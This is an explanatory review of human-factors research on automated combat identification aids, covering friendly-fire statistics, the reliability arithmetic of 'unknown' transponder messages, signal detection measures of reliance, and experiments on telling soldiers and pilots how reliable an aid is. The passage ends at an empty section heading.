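# Showing reliability and confidence in automated combat identification aids

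## What the aids report and how reliance on them is measured

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral before engaging it. Soldiers mostly do this by eye, using uniforms, weapons, movement and their knowledge of who should be where. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, divides the task into awareness of the situation, identification of the target, and the tactics and procedures soldiers use to interpret what they see. Automated combat identification aids give the soldier one more piece of evidence, a message about the target. No aid is right every time. A soldier who believes a wrong message may kill a comrade or spare an enemy, but the aid is no use to a soldier who ignores its messages. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people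 rely on these aids about as much as their reliability justifies. Later studies also tested whether it helps to tell or show people how often the aid is right.

The aids exist because of friendly fire, which killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War and wounded 72 more, according to the defence news site Army Technology. That share of deaths, about 24 percent, led a committee of the US Congress to request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technology research office, published as *Who Goes There* (1993). Military writers had usually put friendly fire at about 2 percent of losses, which made the Gulf figure look abnormal. The study concluded that the 2 percent figure was wrong, because friendly fire accounted for 12 percent of casualties or more wherever good medical records survived from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. About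 61 percent of the Gulf incidents involved ground forces firing on other ground forces, according to *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, from the US military's news service, DVIDS.

An identification aid addresses only some of the causes of friendly fire. Among 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, the Army blamed poor coordination for 45 percent, misidentification of the target for 26 percent and inexperience for 19 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment described misidentification as the last link in a chain of mistakes and thought that compasses and better radios for tanks would prevent some of the deaths. But a check at the moment of firing can also identify friendly forces who are in the wrong place because of someone else's navigation error.

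### How a transponder aid works

Aircraft have carried question-and-answer equipment since the Second World War, but armies began serious work on a version for ground combat only after the Gulf War. In the US Army's system for vehicles, the gunner's laser range finder triggers an encrypted query to the target. A friendly vehicle with the right transponder automatically replies to a valid query, and the gunner receives the message "friend". If no valid reply arrives, the gunner receives "unknown".

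The infantry version follows the same scheme. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (Kogler, 2003), a US Army thesis, describes a laser interrogator on the rifle and a radio transponder on the helmet. The soldier aims at a figure and presses a switch, and the interrogator sends a coded laser pulse along the line of aim. If the figure is wearing a working transponder, the transponder answers by radio and the soldier receives "friend". Otherwise he receives "unknown". *Three combat ID systems for the dismounted soldier* (Brenner and Sherman, 1998) describes hardware with four laser detectors and a radio transmitter on each helmet, and a radio receiver beside the laser on the rifle.

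The query goes out in a narrow beam because one broadcast in all directions would trigger every friendly transponder nearby, and the shooter could not match the replies to the targets. The reply can be a radio signal sent in all directions because only the soldier the beam hits sends one.

Infantry did not get such a device quickly. *Fix combat ID*, in Armed Forces Journal, later proposed replacing the radio with coin-sized reflective tags sewn to the helmet and displaying "FRIEND" or "UNKNOWN" in the crosshairs of a scope. In May 2013 the US Army was still asking companies for ideas (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Army reaches out to industry for transponder technology to separate friend from foe*, 2013). The experiments have therefore used imitations. Kogler fitted a real rifle with a switch and a headset that played "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown". Canadian researchers used a modified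 computer game in which a light on the rifle turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else.

### What "friend" and "unknown" are worth

A "friend" message is almost certainly correct, because an enemy would have to return a valid encrypted reply to produce a false one. Replaying a recorded reply would work only until the codes changed, and armies change them often for this reason. Some risk remains, for example from a captured helmet, but the experiments generally treat "friend" as always right.

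A transponder aid reports "unknown" for enemies and civilians, but also for friends whose transponders have a flat battery, a missing part or battle damage, and for allied soldiers whose army never bought the system. Terrain can also block the beam, and dust can weaken it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that equipment of this kind does little good until nearly everyone on the friendly side has it, and that sharing it with temporary allies means giving secret technology to people who may not stay allies. The aid reports uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance alike as "unknown", whereas *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that an automated estimate should convey all three to the soldier.

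The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a missing reply is not positive evidence of an enemy. As a warning to soldiers this is sound. As a statement about probability it is too strong, because silence does shift the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *a* be the share of friends who answer, and suppose that enemies never answer and that every target is either a friend or an enemy. Then

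P(enemy | "unknown") = P(enemy) / [P(enemy) + P(friend) × (1 − *a*)]

This probability is the reliability of the "unknown" message, or how often, over many targets, a target reported as "unknown" is an enemy. Using 200 targets as an example makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Hostile targets | Friends who answer | Enemies marked "unknown" | Friends marked "unknown" | Reliability of "unknown" |
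|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | half | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 of 200 | three quarters | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 40 of 200 | half | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 40 of 200 | three quarters | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The second and fourth rows describe the same equipment in the same state of repair, but the reliability of "unknown" falls from 80 to 50 percent because the mix of targets differs. A reliability figure shown on a display or read out in a briefing is therefore correct for only one mix of targets. The experimenter fixes the mix in a laboratory, but on patrol nobody knows it, and it can change from one street to the next.

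Civilians lower the reliability of "unknown" further. If 200 targets include 80 enemies, 80 friends and 40 civilians, and three quarters of the friends answer, "unknown" covers 80 enemies, 20 friends and 40 civilians. Its reliability is then 57 percent, compared with 80 percent without the civilians.

Whatever the mix of friends and enemies, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is an enemy by 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of friends who answer. The odds double if half of friends answer and quadruple if three quarters do. A soldier who knew this factor could apply it to his own estimate of the mix, although this would be hard to do while aiming a rifle.

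Authors in this literature use "reliability" for different quantities, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kogler mentions an estimate of nearly 99 percent for the infantry hardware, but a figure like that covers only working equipment and leaves out friends who have none. In one condition of his own experiment, he used "60% reliability" to mean that three of the five friendly targets answered. The scenario also contained ten enemy targets, so "unknown" came up twelve times and was right ten times, which is a reliability of 83 percent by the definition used here. Kogler's aid was therefore more reliable than the 67 percent aid in a later study, even though his figure of 60 percent is lower.

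### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of error

Aid confidence is a separate figure that the aid attaches to one target, such as 70 percent for the man by the wall. Software that finds targets in camera images can produce this figure, but a transponder aid cannot, because a valid reply either arrives or does not.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the aid's message changes the user's decisions. A person can report high trust in an aid and still shoot exactly as he would have without it. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the aid's actual reliability by about the right amount. Researchers call it misuse when users rely too heavily on an imperfect aid, and disuse when they rely too little on a useful one.

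Reliance is hard to measure because counting how often people act in line with the aid is not enough. A participant who shoots after "unknown" may have followed the message, or he may have recognised an enemy uniform and ignored the message. Bryant noted that earlier studies had not clearly defined reliance on automation. The Canadian project took its solution from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one answer.

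The theory starts from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of enemies that the participant shoots. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of friends that he shoots. Both go through the function z, which turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

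A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell enemies from friends, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means the person leans towards shooting, and a positive c means they lean towards holding fire. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, print the same formula but describe positive values as a readiness to shoot. This is the reverse of what the formula gives, so anyone comparing studies has to check the sign. Stanislaw and Todorov, in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give general methods for computing these quantities.

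Suppose one soldier shoots 77 percent of enemies and 23 percent of friends, and another shoots 89 percent of enemies and 39 percent of friends. Both have a d′ of 1.5, which means they distinguish enemies from friends equally well. The second soldier is more willing to fire, with a c of −0.46 compared with 0 for the first.

Expectation alone can produce something like this difference. In one experiment of the Canadian project, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When they read before a block of trials that there was a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts, but they detected real ones no better and made marginally more false alarms. The effect on false alarms was weak, so the result is suggestive at best. It fits what the Office of Technology Assessment had heard about air defence exercises, where a crew that had just come under attack was more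 likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

An aid can change both measures at once, which makes results harder to interpret. When Bryant and Smith gave 24 volunteers a simulated rifle interrogator that never failed, hits, false alarms and d′ all rose. The rise in d′ reflected the information the aid supplied, not better eyesight. To see how a person treats "unknown", the analyst has to compute H and F from only the targets the aid labelled "unknown", where the person has nothing further to go on but their own eyesight.

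Measuring bias requires many trials per person, which favours computer simulations over live ranges. Kogler's scenarios had five friendly targets each, and in the 60 percent condition only two of those came up "unknown". A participant's false alarm rate on "unknown" targets in a single scenario could therefore only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and z has no finite value at 0 or 100.

### The best possible bias

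Signal detection theory also supplies a standard for judging people. It assumes that each target gives the soldier an impression of hostility, which is stronger on average for enemies than for friends. The impressions from enemies and friends form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the soldier fires when an impression passes some threshold. The height of the enemy curve divided by the height of the friend curve at that threshold is called β (beta), a second measure of response bias. It is 1 for a neutral shooter, below 1 for someone who fires readily and above 1 for a cautious shooter, and it relates to c by ln β = c × d′. A person could put the threshold anywhere, but as Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* explains, people are usually assumed to put it where it gives the best overall outcome.

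The threshold that achieves this has a simple form:

optimal β = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of missing an enemy]

The full version also adds the gain from each correct decision to the loss from the corresponding error. After an "unknown" message, the relevant probabilities are those among "unknown" targets, which depend on the aid's reliability. At 67 percent reliability the odds of friend to enemy are 1 to 2, and at 80 percent they are 1 to 4.

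Wang, Jamieson and Hollands turned this into a measure of reliance in 2008 and used it in their 2009 experiment on telling users an aid's reliability. As Bryant summarises the method, the experimenter fixes the share of enemies and the payoffs, computes the optimal bias for each condition, and compares it with the participants' bias. Someone who relies on the "unknown" message becomes more willing to shoot when that message is more reliable, so reliance shows up as a shift in bias between conditions. A shift smaller than the optimal one means that the person relies too little on the aid, and a larger shift means that they rely on it too much.

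Suppose a shooter has a d′ of 1.5 and meets equal numbers of friends and enemies, and the two errors are equally bad. With no aid, the optimal β is 1, c is 0, and he fires at 23 percent of friends. With an aid whose "unknown" is 67 percent reliable, the optimal β is 0.5 and c is ln(0.5)/1.5, or −0.46. At this lower threshold, he fires at about 39 percent of the friends who give no reply. At 80 percent reliability, β is 0.25, c is −0.92, and he fires at about 57 percent of them.

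The ideal user of a better aid shoots more than half of the friends whom the aid fails to recognise, but there are fewer such friends to shoot. Out of 100 friends and 100 enemies, the unaided shooter hits 23 friends and lets 23 enemies go. With the 67 percent aid he hits 19 friends (39 percent of the 50 who do not answer) and lets 11 enemies go. With the 80 percent aid he hits 14 friends and lets 5 enemies go. Both kinds of error fall overall, but a soldier with a broken transponder is in more danger among comrades who use the aid well than among comrades who have none.

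In these results, the two errors count as equally bad, which few soldiers would accept. The next table shows the same calculation with shooting a friend counted as four times as bad as missing an enemy.

| Condition | Relative cost of shooting a friend | Optimal β | Optimal c | Fires at friends who give no reply | Fires at enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 23% | 77% |
| "Unknown" 67% reliable | 1 | 0.5 | −0.46 | 39% | 89% |
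| "Unknown" 80% reliable | 1 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 57% | 95% |
| No aid | 4 | 4 | +0.92 | 5% | 43% |
| "Unknown" 67% reliable | 4 | 2 | +0.46 | 11% | 61% |
| "Unknown" 80% reliable | 4 | 1 | 0 | 23% | 77% |

*In the rows without an aid, no friend gives a reply, so the percentage applies to all friends.*

As the first and last rows show, a participant who sees "unknown", knows that it is 80 percent reliable, and fires at 23 percent of friends is ignoring the aid if the two errors are equally bad. The same behaviour is perfect use of the aid if a friend's life counts four times as much as a missed enemy. Whether his reliance counts as calibrated therefore depends on the relative weight given to the two errors, which somebody has to assume.

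In real combat, the relative harm of firing on a friend and failing to fire on an enemy varies a great deal. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted the defence of an aircraft carrier with the layered air defence of a wide front. A single attacker that reaches a carrier can be ruinous, so an approaching aircraft is treated as hostile unless it shows that it is friendly. On a wide front, another battery will be able to fire at an attacker that gets past the first, so an unidentified aircraft is presumed friendly. Tank crews are in a position more like the carrier's, because the tank that fires first usually wins and hesitating may get the crew killed. The Office also warned that very strict precautions against friendly fire could raise total losses, because the enemy would kill more soldiers as a result than the precautions saved.

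Participants have their own views of how bad it is to shoot a friend compared with failing to shoot an enemy. In pilot studies for the Canadian simulation, people worried so much about shooting friends that Bryant and Smith judged them overly cautious. To make participants shoot more in the main experiment, the researchers told them that the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage. That is a sensible fix for a study comparing devices, but it also shows how much "too cautious" depends on the experimenter's view of the stakes.

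The shift in c between conditions is a more robust measure of reliance than the value of c in any one condition. From no aid to the 80 percent aid, the optimal c drops by 0.92 whether the costs are equal or four to one. The cost ratio multiplies β by the same factor in every condition, so it cancels out of the difference. An experimenter who measures reliance by the shift therefore does not need to know how much participants value a friend, provided that this value and their sensitivity stay the same across conditions. The cost ratio does not cancel out in a study that tests people at a single level of reliability.

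The condition that payoffs stay stable may be harder to meet than it seems. Biegler and Brandtzæg, in *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, note that the standard formula assumes constant payoffs, and they cite work in which changing payoffs could reverse the sign of the optimal bias. In a firefight, the danger of waiting can change within seconds. Most laboratory tasks avoid the problem by treating each target as a separate event with the same stakes.

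Changes in the mix of targets do not cancel out. Suppose a soldier has learned that "unknown" is 80 percent reliable, then moves to an area where only one target in five is hostile and the correct figure is 50 percent. If shooting a friend and letting an enemy go are equally bad, he should fire at 23 percent of the friends who do not reply, but if he acts on the number he was given, he will fire at 57 percent. Over 200 targets, he would kill about 23 friends instead of 9 and let 2 enemies go instead of 9. He would do this even though his reliance perfectly matches the number he was given, because that number is wrong for the new area.

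### Sluggish beta

People rarely reach the optimal bias, even when an experiment gives them all the information they need. When researchers change the share of targets or the payoffs, participants usually move their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. Human factors researchers call this sluggish beta. It also appears in tasks without an aid, so it is not specific to automation.

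People seem to show the same habit with aids that give one of two messages. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection (2022)* describes a model, dating back to Robinson and Sorkin (1985), in which the user shifts the threshold towards the aid's diagnosis on each trial, but by less than would be best. On this account, people take notice of the aid but benefit from it less than they could.

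This makes it harder to judge whether soldiers have taken in what they were told about an aid. If the earlier shooter, with a d′ of 1.5 and equal costs, is told that "unknown" is 80 percent reliable but makes only half of the ideal shift, he moves c to −0.46 instead of −0.92 and fires at 39 percent of the friends who do not answer. An ideal shooter would do the same if he believed the figure was 67 percent, or if he accepted the 80 percent but thought a friend's death twice as bad as a missed enemy.

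Testing participants without the aid helps to separate these people. The one who weighs friends more heavily will already be cautious without it, firing at 11 percent of friends, while the other two fire at 23 percent. Sluggishness and disbelief are harder to tell apart, because both leave the unaided threshold unchanged and shrink the shift. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to ask participants how often they think the aid is right and compare their answers with their actions.

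## Experiments before reliability was displayed to soldiers, 1993 to 2007

Before anyone displayed an aid's reliability to soldiers, some experimenters varied the quality of an aid and checked whether people's decisions changed with it. Others attached a confidence figure to each piece of advice. In most of this work, decisions depended weakly or not at all on the aid's quality.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of military terrain, some with camouflaged soldiers. An automated detection system advised the students and was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, even when reliability was low, and the students did not seem especially sensitive to how reliable the system was. The researchers suggested that a general bias towards automation,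 excessive trust or poor motivation might explain the results, and called for the study to be repeated in a more stressful and realistic setting. Kogler's summary of the study does not mention that the students were told the system's reliability, so they probably had to work it out for themselves. Their task was also to detect soldiers, not to tell friend from enemy.

### Twelve soldiers on a firing range

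In 1995, Karsh and colleagues studied battlefield identification information in a simulated tank engagement. Kogler later used a real range and live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers aged 19 to 25, all qualified as marksmen or better, fired M16 rifles at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. Friendly silhouettes had standard US Army camouflage, and enemy silhouettes had a Vietnam-era tiger-stripe pattern. Each target stayed up for three to four seconds unless the soldier hit it.

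Each soldier shot nine scenarios of fifteen targets each. The soldier had no aid in three scenarios, an aid that recognised every friend in three, and an aid that recognised three out of five friends in three. Within each set of three, the soldier wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light. With the darkest pair, the light was close to that at dusk.

Before each scenario, Kogler told the soldiers whether they had no aid, a 100 percent reliable aid or a 60 percent reliable one. After comments from participants in a pilot test, he added this briefing and two orders, which were to shoot every threat on sight and to keep fire on friends and non-combatants to a minimum.

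The 60 percent figure could mislead soldiers, because the reliability of "unknown" was 83 percent. Two thirds of all targets were enemies, so a soldier who took "60 percent reliable" as the chance that an unknown target was hostile would have concluded that the message lowered that chance from 67 to 60 percent, when it actually raised it to 83 percent.

With the perfect aid, nobody fired at a friend in 180 presentations. The results for the other two conditions are below, added up from Kogler's data on individual soldiers.

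| Light through the goggles | Friends fired at, no aid | Friends fired at, 60% aid | Share of unrecognised friends fired at, 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

*The last column assumes that nobody fired after hearing "friend". The data fit this: no soldier fired at more than two friends in any scenario with the 60% aid, and two was the number it failed to recognise.*

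The imperfect aid more than halved friendly fire overall, from 83 friends fired on to 38. But with only twelve soldiers, the difference between this aid and no aid was statistically clear only when they wore the darkest goggles.

Kogler interpreted the 2 percent condition as a case of misuse, in which soldiers who could hardly see relied on the aid and fired at two friends it had wrongly labelled "unknown". The last column of the table makes this interpretation doubtful. In the darkest goggles, the soldiers fired at 71 percent of the friends the aid failed to recognise, but they had fired at 68 percent of friends without the aid. The poor light is enough to explain nearly all of those shots. Across all three pairs of goggles, they fired at 53 percent of unrecognised friends, compared with 46 percent of friends when unaided, a difference of about five shots that could easily be chance.

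A soldier using the aid optimally would have fired at more of the friends it failed to recognise. When three friends in five answer, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is an enemy by 2.5, in this case from 2:1 to 5:1. Without the aid, the soldiers fired at 46 percent of friends and roughly 90 percent of enemies, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. At that sensitivity, the ideal shift in threshold would have led a soldier to fire at about 70 percent of the unrecognised friends. The estimate is rough because it pools twelve people and three levels of light, and because some of the missed enemies may have dropped out of sight too soon. It suggests that the soldiers relied too little on "unknown", the opposite of what Kogler concluded. They seem to have obeyed "friend" completely and otherwise fired much as they did without the aid.

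The soldiers' self-reports were a little different. After each scenario, Kogler asked them how much they had relied on their own vision and how much on the aid. They attributed a little over half of their decision to vision in the clearest goggles and less than a fifth in the darkest. The announced reliability affected their answers much less. They attributed about 31 percent to vision with the perfect aid and 41 percent with the imperfect one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even soldiers who heard the reliability figure just before shooting reported only a modest change in reliance, and their shooting gives little sign that they acted on "unknown".

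Kogler recorded 1,025 interrogations for the 1,080 targets that appeared while soldiers were using an aid. He had expected the extra step to slow them down, but their first shot at an enemy came after an average of 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without one, even though interrogating a target took 1.9 seconds. Apparently the soldiers made up the time by deciding faster once they had the answer. They missed about one enemy in ten with or without an aid, so the drop in friendly fire did not come from a general reluctance to shoot.

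The experiment had no group that used the aid without the briefing, so it cannot show what the briefing contributed. The visual task was also simpler than most real ones, because it used only two camouflage patterns and included no civilians or enemies in borrowed uniforms.

### Confidence figures in the cockpit

Aircraft designers had faced a related problem in the 1980s, when they planned expert systems to relieve overloaded fighter pilots. These programs apply stored rules to a situation and recommend an action. They choose the option most likely to be right, whether its probability is 90 percent or 40. Pilots used to know which sensor a piece of information came from and how far they could trust that sensor. A program that merges data from several sensors hides this from them.

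Emerson, Reising and Britten-Austin had described two ways a program could handle uncertainty in 1987. It could show the pilot a probability for each item, or it could resolve the uncertainty by its own rules and spare the pilot the work. Many pilots said they preferred to see the probabilities and decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, tested whether seeing the probabilities helped.

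The participants were 45 US Air Force pilots, who averaged about 2,100 flying hours, and 45 university students with no flying experience. Each person looked at ten still pictures of a cockpit display and chose one of three actions as quickly as possible, such as attacking one target or all of them. A simulated expert system, built on the judgement of ten experienced fighter pilots, rated the three options. Participants were then given six driving problems described in words. In one, a driver who was late and could afford only four gallons of fuel had to choose between three roads, which the system rated at 25, 63 and 12 percent.

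Participants saw the ratings in one of four formats, and a control group saw the options with no ratings at all.

| How the system's confidence appeared | Mean time to decide |
|---|---|
| In words: high, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| As ranks: 1, 2 or 3 | 12.3 seconds |
| No confidence information | 12.9 seconds |
| As bars, like thermometers | 14.0 seconds |
| As percentages | 14.7 seconds |

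Pilots and students both responded fastest with words. In the aircraft task, people responded significantly more slowly with percentages or bars than with no information. These comparisons are less certain than the reported significance levels imply, because the analysis treated 1,425 responses from only 90 people as separate observations.

The ratings changed how long participants took, but seeing which option the system rated best did not make them detectably more likely to choose it. This was true even of the students in the aircraft task, who had no experience to rely on and chose something other than the best option 42 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the pilots. The ratings also barely changed participants' confidence in their own decisions. Each format produced only about 180 choices in the aircraft task, so a small effect on choices could have gone unnoticed, but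 a large one would have shown.

Endsley and Kiris thought that the students might have been guessing, either because they did not trust the system or because they did not care about the result. Guessing among three options would have produced about 67 percent wrong choices, so the students were getting some information from the pictures. They seem to have preferred their own untrained reading of the display to the advice beside it. Distrust would have been reasonable, because the report of the experiment describes no track record for the system, and a student who saw "75%" could not have known whether options with that rating turned out best three times in four. A confidence figure is worth following only if it matches how often the aid is right, and users have to be told that it does.

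The experiment compared whole formats, so its results don't show how choices changed as the stated confidence rose or fell. Selcon's 1990 study, from which Endsley and Kiris adapted the driving problems, comes closer to showing this. Probabilities helped people decide faster and feel surer only when one option was clearly ahead. When the probabilities were close together, people took longer than they did with no probabilities. They were evidently reading the numbers, but from a near tie they could learn only that the choice was hard, which didn't help them make it. That information might be useful to a planner with an hour to spare, but it doesn't justify the delay for a pilot with ten seconds.

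In a simulated flight task run by Aretz and colleagues in 1986, pilots who had to request advice from a decision aid flew worse missions, because asking took effort they needed elsewhere. When the same advice appeared automatically, they did better than pilots without any. Endsley and Kiris tested people who had nothing else to do, so their decision times probably understate how much reading a percentage would slow a pilot in flight. Because displaying probabilities had not improved people's choices, Endsley and Kiris doubted that designers should display them at all, and recommended words over numbers where speed matters.

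### A number against an image

An operator using recognition software to search images for targets has two sources of evidence, the picture and the software's number. By Bayes' rule, if the two are independent, the better source should move the odds further, so the operator should give the number more weight as the software improves relative to the images. Suppose the picture alone gives odds of 2 to 1 that a target is present. A weak indication from the software that multiplies the odds by 1.5 brings them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A strong one that multiplies them by 4 brings them to 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

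Entin, MacMillan and Serfaty (1994), in *Human fusion of image and numeric information in machine-aided target recognition*, compared an ideal Bayesian model with a looser version fitted to operators' actual detection rates. In the fitted model, operators relied less, not more, on the system's numbers as the quality of the numbers rose relative to that of the images. Entin and colleagues concluded that people may find it hard to judge the value of the numbers compared with their own reading of an image.

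This result is stranger than the insensitivity of Dzindolet's students, and it depends on a fitted model describing the operators correctly. It also seems to conflict with the reports of Kogler's soldiers, who said they relied on the aid more as their own view got worse. The tasks differ enough that both could be true, because people may notice changes in their own evidence much more readily than changes in the machine's. A soldier in dark goggles can tell at once that he cannot see, but an operator has no such direct sign that a column of numbers has become more accurate.

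### Would telling them help?

Experts sometimes take an aid's quality into account. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested twelve professional radar image analysts, matching each block of images marked by the software with a similar unmarked block. Reliability meant the percentage of the software's marks that fell on real targets. When it was higher, the analysts found more of the real targets but also reported more false ones. This suggests that they were more willing to say "target", as they would be if they relied more on the marks. Setter and colleagues advised developers to give analysts valid assessments of the system's reliability.

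That advice assumes that people rely on aids badly because they do not know how reliable the aids are. Dzindolet's and Entin's results fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if people knew roughly how reliable the aid was and failed to act on it. Kogler's soldiers had a reliability figure and seem to have made little use of it when the aid answered "unknown", though the figure was a poor guide to that answer. To test whether knowing an aid's reliability helps people rely on it more appropriately, an experimenter has to give two groups the same aid and tell only one group how often its "unknown" is right. Researchers in Toronto later ran this comparison.

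## Telling users the reliability in advance, 2008 to 2011

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 participants a simulated rifle-mounted aid and told half of them how reliable it was. All participants completed blocks of trials with and without the aid, and its reliability varied between the aided blocks. Participants who were told the reliability were better at matching their readiness to shoot to it than those who had to judge it for themselves.

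### What knowing the number changed

The aid answered with a light, and the participant decided whether to fire. The team measured reliance by comparing participants' bias with the optimal bias for each condition. The team also asked participants how reliable they thought the aid was, and used a questionnaire to measure their trust in the aid's messages. These measures separated participants' beliefs about the aid from their attitude to it and their use of it.

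Bryant reports in his summary of the project that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Chance variation makes this hard even with full feedback. Suppose a participant sees 30 "unknown" messages and afterwards learns who every target was. If the messages are right 67 percent of the time, he will usually count between 15 and 25 enemies, and if they are right 80 percent of the time, between 20 and 28. A count of 22 is therefore consistent with either reliability. Shooters seldom get this much information, because a person they don't shoot may leave without revealing which side he was on.

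A user who cannot tell a good aid from a mediocre one will rely too little on the good one and too much on the mediocre one. The shooter in the earlier examples has a d′ of 1.5, meets equal numbers of friends and enemies, and minds both errors equally. If he treats both aids as 73 percent reliable, he fires at about 47 percent of the friends who do not answer, whichever aid he has. The ideal is 39 percent with the weaker aid and 57 percent with the better one. His average reliance across the two aids looks about right, so the problem is visible only when his reliance is compared between levels of reliability.

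It is less clear how many lives the correction would save. The next table shows this shooter's total errors, friends shot plus enemies missed, in encounters with 100 friends and 100 enemies.

| How he treats "unknown" | Errors with the 67% aid | Errors with the 80% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 34.0 | 28.3 |
| Treats it as 73% reliable | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Knows its true reliability and responds ideally | 30.6 | 18.9 |

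Telling a soldier exactly how reliable an "unknown" message is prevents less than one error in 200 targets if his guess was already reasonable, and three to nine if he would otherwise have ignored the message. Disclosure therefore helps most when people would disregard "unknown" altogether, as Kogler's soldiers seem to have done, or badly misjudge its reliability. A study can find that disclosure clearly improves calibration without finding many fewer deaths.

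Earlier experiments had not settled whether people rely badly on aids because they do not know how reliable the aids are or because they fail to act on what they know. In Toronto, people who were told the aid's reliability used it better than people who were not, so ignorance was at least part of the problem.

Bryant writes that informing participants "led to appropriate trust in, and reliance on, the system". The comparison between the groups supports only the more modest claim that reliance was more appropriate with disclosure than without it. That would be true even of someone who moved only halfway to the ideal threshold, and sluggish beta gives reason to expect that many people stop about there.

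The experimenters also controlled the mix of targets, so they could give participants the correct reliability figure, which nobody could do on patrol. The Canadian project had planned to test its models of identification decisions in a field exercise but dropped the test. Exercise organisers had their own training goals and were reluctant to rearrange them for a controlled comparison. Bryant looked into Exercise Bold Quest Plus, held at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the decisions, and the forward air controllers, who make many of the important ones, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part.

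### Does trust connect belief to action?

The answers about belief and trust were harder to interpret. Participants who thought the aid more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief in the aid's reliability was not clearly related to reliance on it. The researchers inferred that this belief affects shooting only through its effect on trust.

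The idea fits Lee and See's broader theory, in *Trust in automation*, that trust guides reliance when complexity and unexpected situations make it impractical to understand a machine completely. A transponder aid is an unusual case because nearly everything the user needs to know about "unknown" is contained in one number. A person who has that number and believes it could set a threshold without relying on trust in the aid. The theory therefore suggests that trust would matter more among the participants who did not have the number.

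Twenty-four people are too few to settle the matter. Bryant gives the direction of the correlations but not their sizes. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If belief affects reliance only through trust, in a simple chain, and belief correlates with trust at 0.5 and trust with reliance at 0.5, then belief and reliance should correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An experiment with 24 people would detect a correlation of that size about one time in five, so the researchers would probably have missed it even if they were right about trust.

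The same pattern could also have appeared if they were wrong. People may answer a trust questionnaire based partly on how accurate they think the aid is and partly on how they remember using it. Someone who has followed the light for several blocks may conclude that he must trust it. Trust scores would then correlate with both belief and reliance, even if belief and reliance were unrelated. The chain predicts a correlation of 0.25 between belief and reliance, whereas this alternative predicts zero. A study would need over 120 participants to have a good chance of telling the two explanations apart.

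The correlations are also harder to interpret because half of the participants had been told the aid's true reliability. If they believed it, they would all have given nearly the same answer when asked how reliable the aid was, and we could learn little from their answers about why some of them relied on it more than others.

None of this weakens the main result. The experimenters chose who got the reliability figure, so that group's better reliance on the aid is evidence that the figure made the difference. The role of trust is much less certain because the experimenters did not control who trusted the aid.

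### Changing trust without changing reliance

A better test is to change people's trust and see whether their reliance changes too. The team's second experiment came close to this, although its purpose was to find out whether their simulated aids differed from real prototypes in ways that would affect users. The researchers varied how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took. This changed participants' trust in the feedback but generally not their reliance on it.

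Such details would understandably affect trust. A simulated aid can respond as soon as the rifle points at someone, whereas Kogler's soldiers had to press a switch. Bryant and Smith's participants pressed a key, and an unlit light could mean either that the target was not a friend or that the participant had forgotten to press the key. The Toronto team concluded that a manually operated aid should acknowledge each activation. It also wanted aids to display the reliability of their feedback, and proposed several designs.

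Bryant still thought that a change in trust might influence how people use an aid. The result gives that idea little support, because trust changed but reliance mostly did not. The link could be weak. With a correlation of 0.5, a design that raised trust by half a standard deviation would raise reliance by only a quarter of one, which a small experiment would often miss. So trust may have a modest effect on what people do, but a trust score is a poor substitute for a record of their decisions, because changing an aid's light could raise users' trust without changing how they shoot.

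### A map ten seconds out of date

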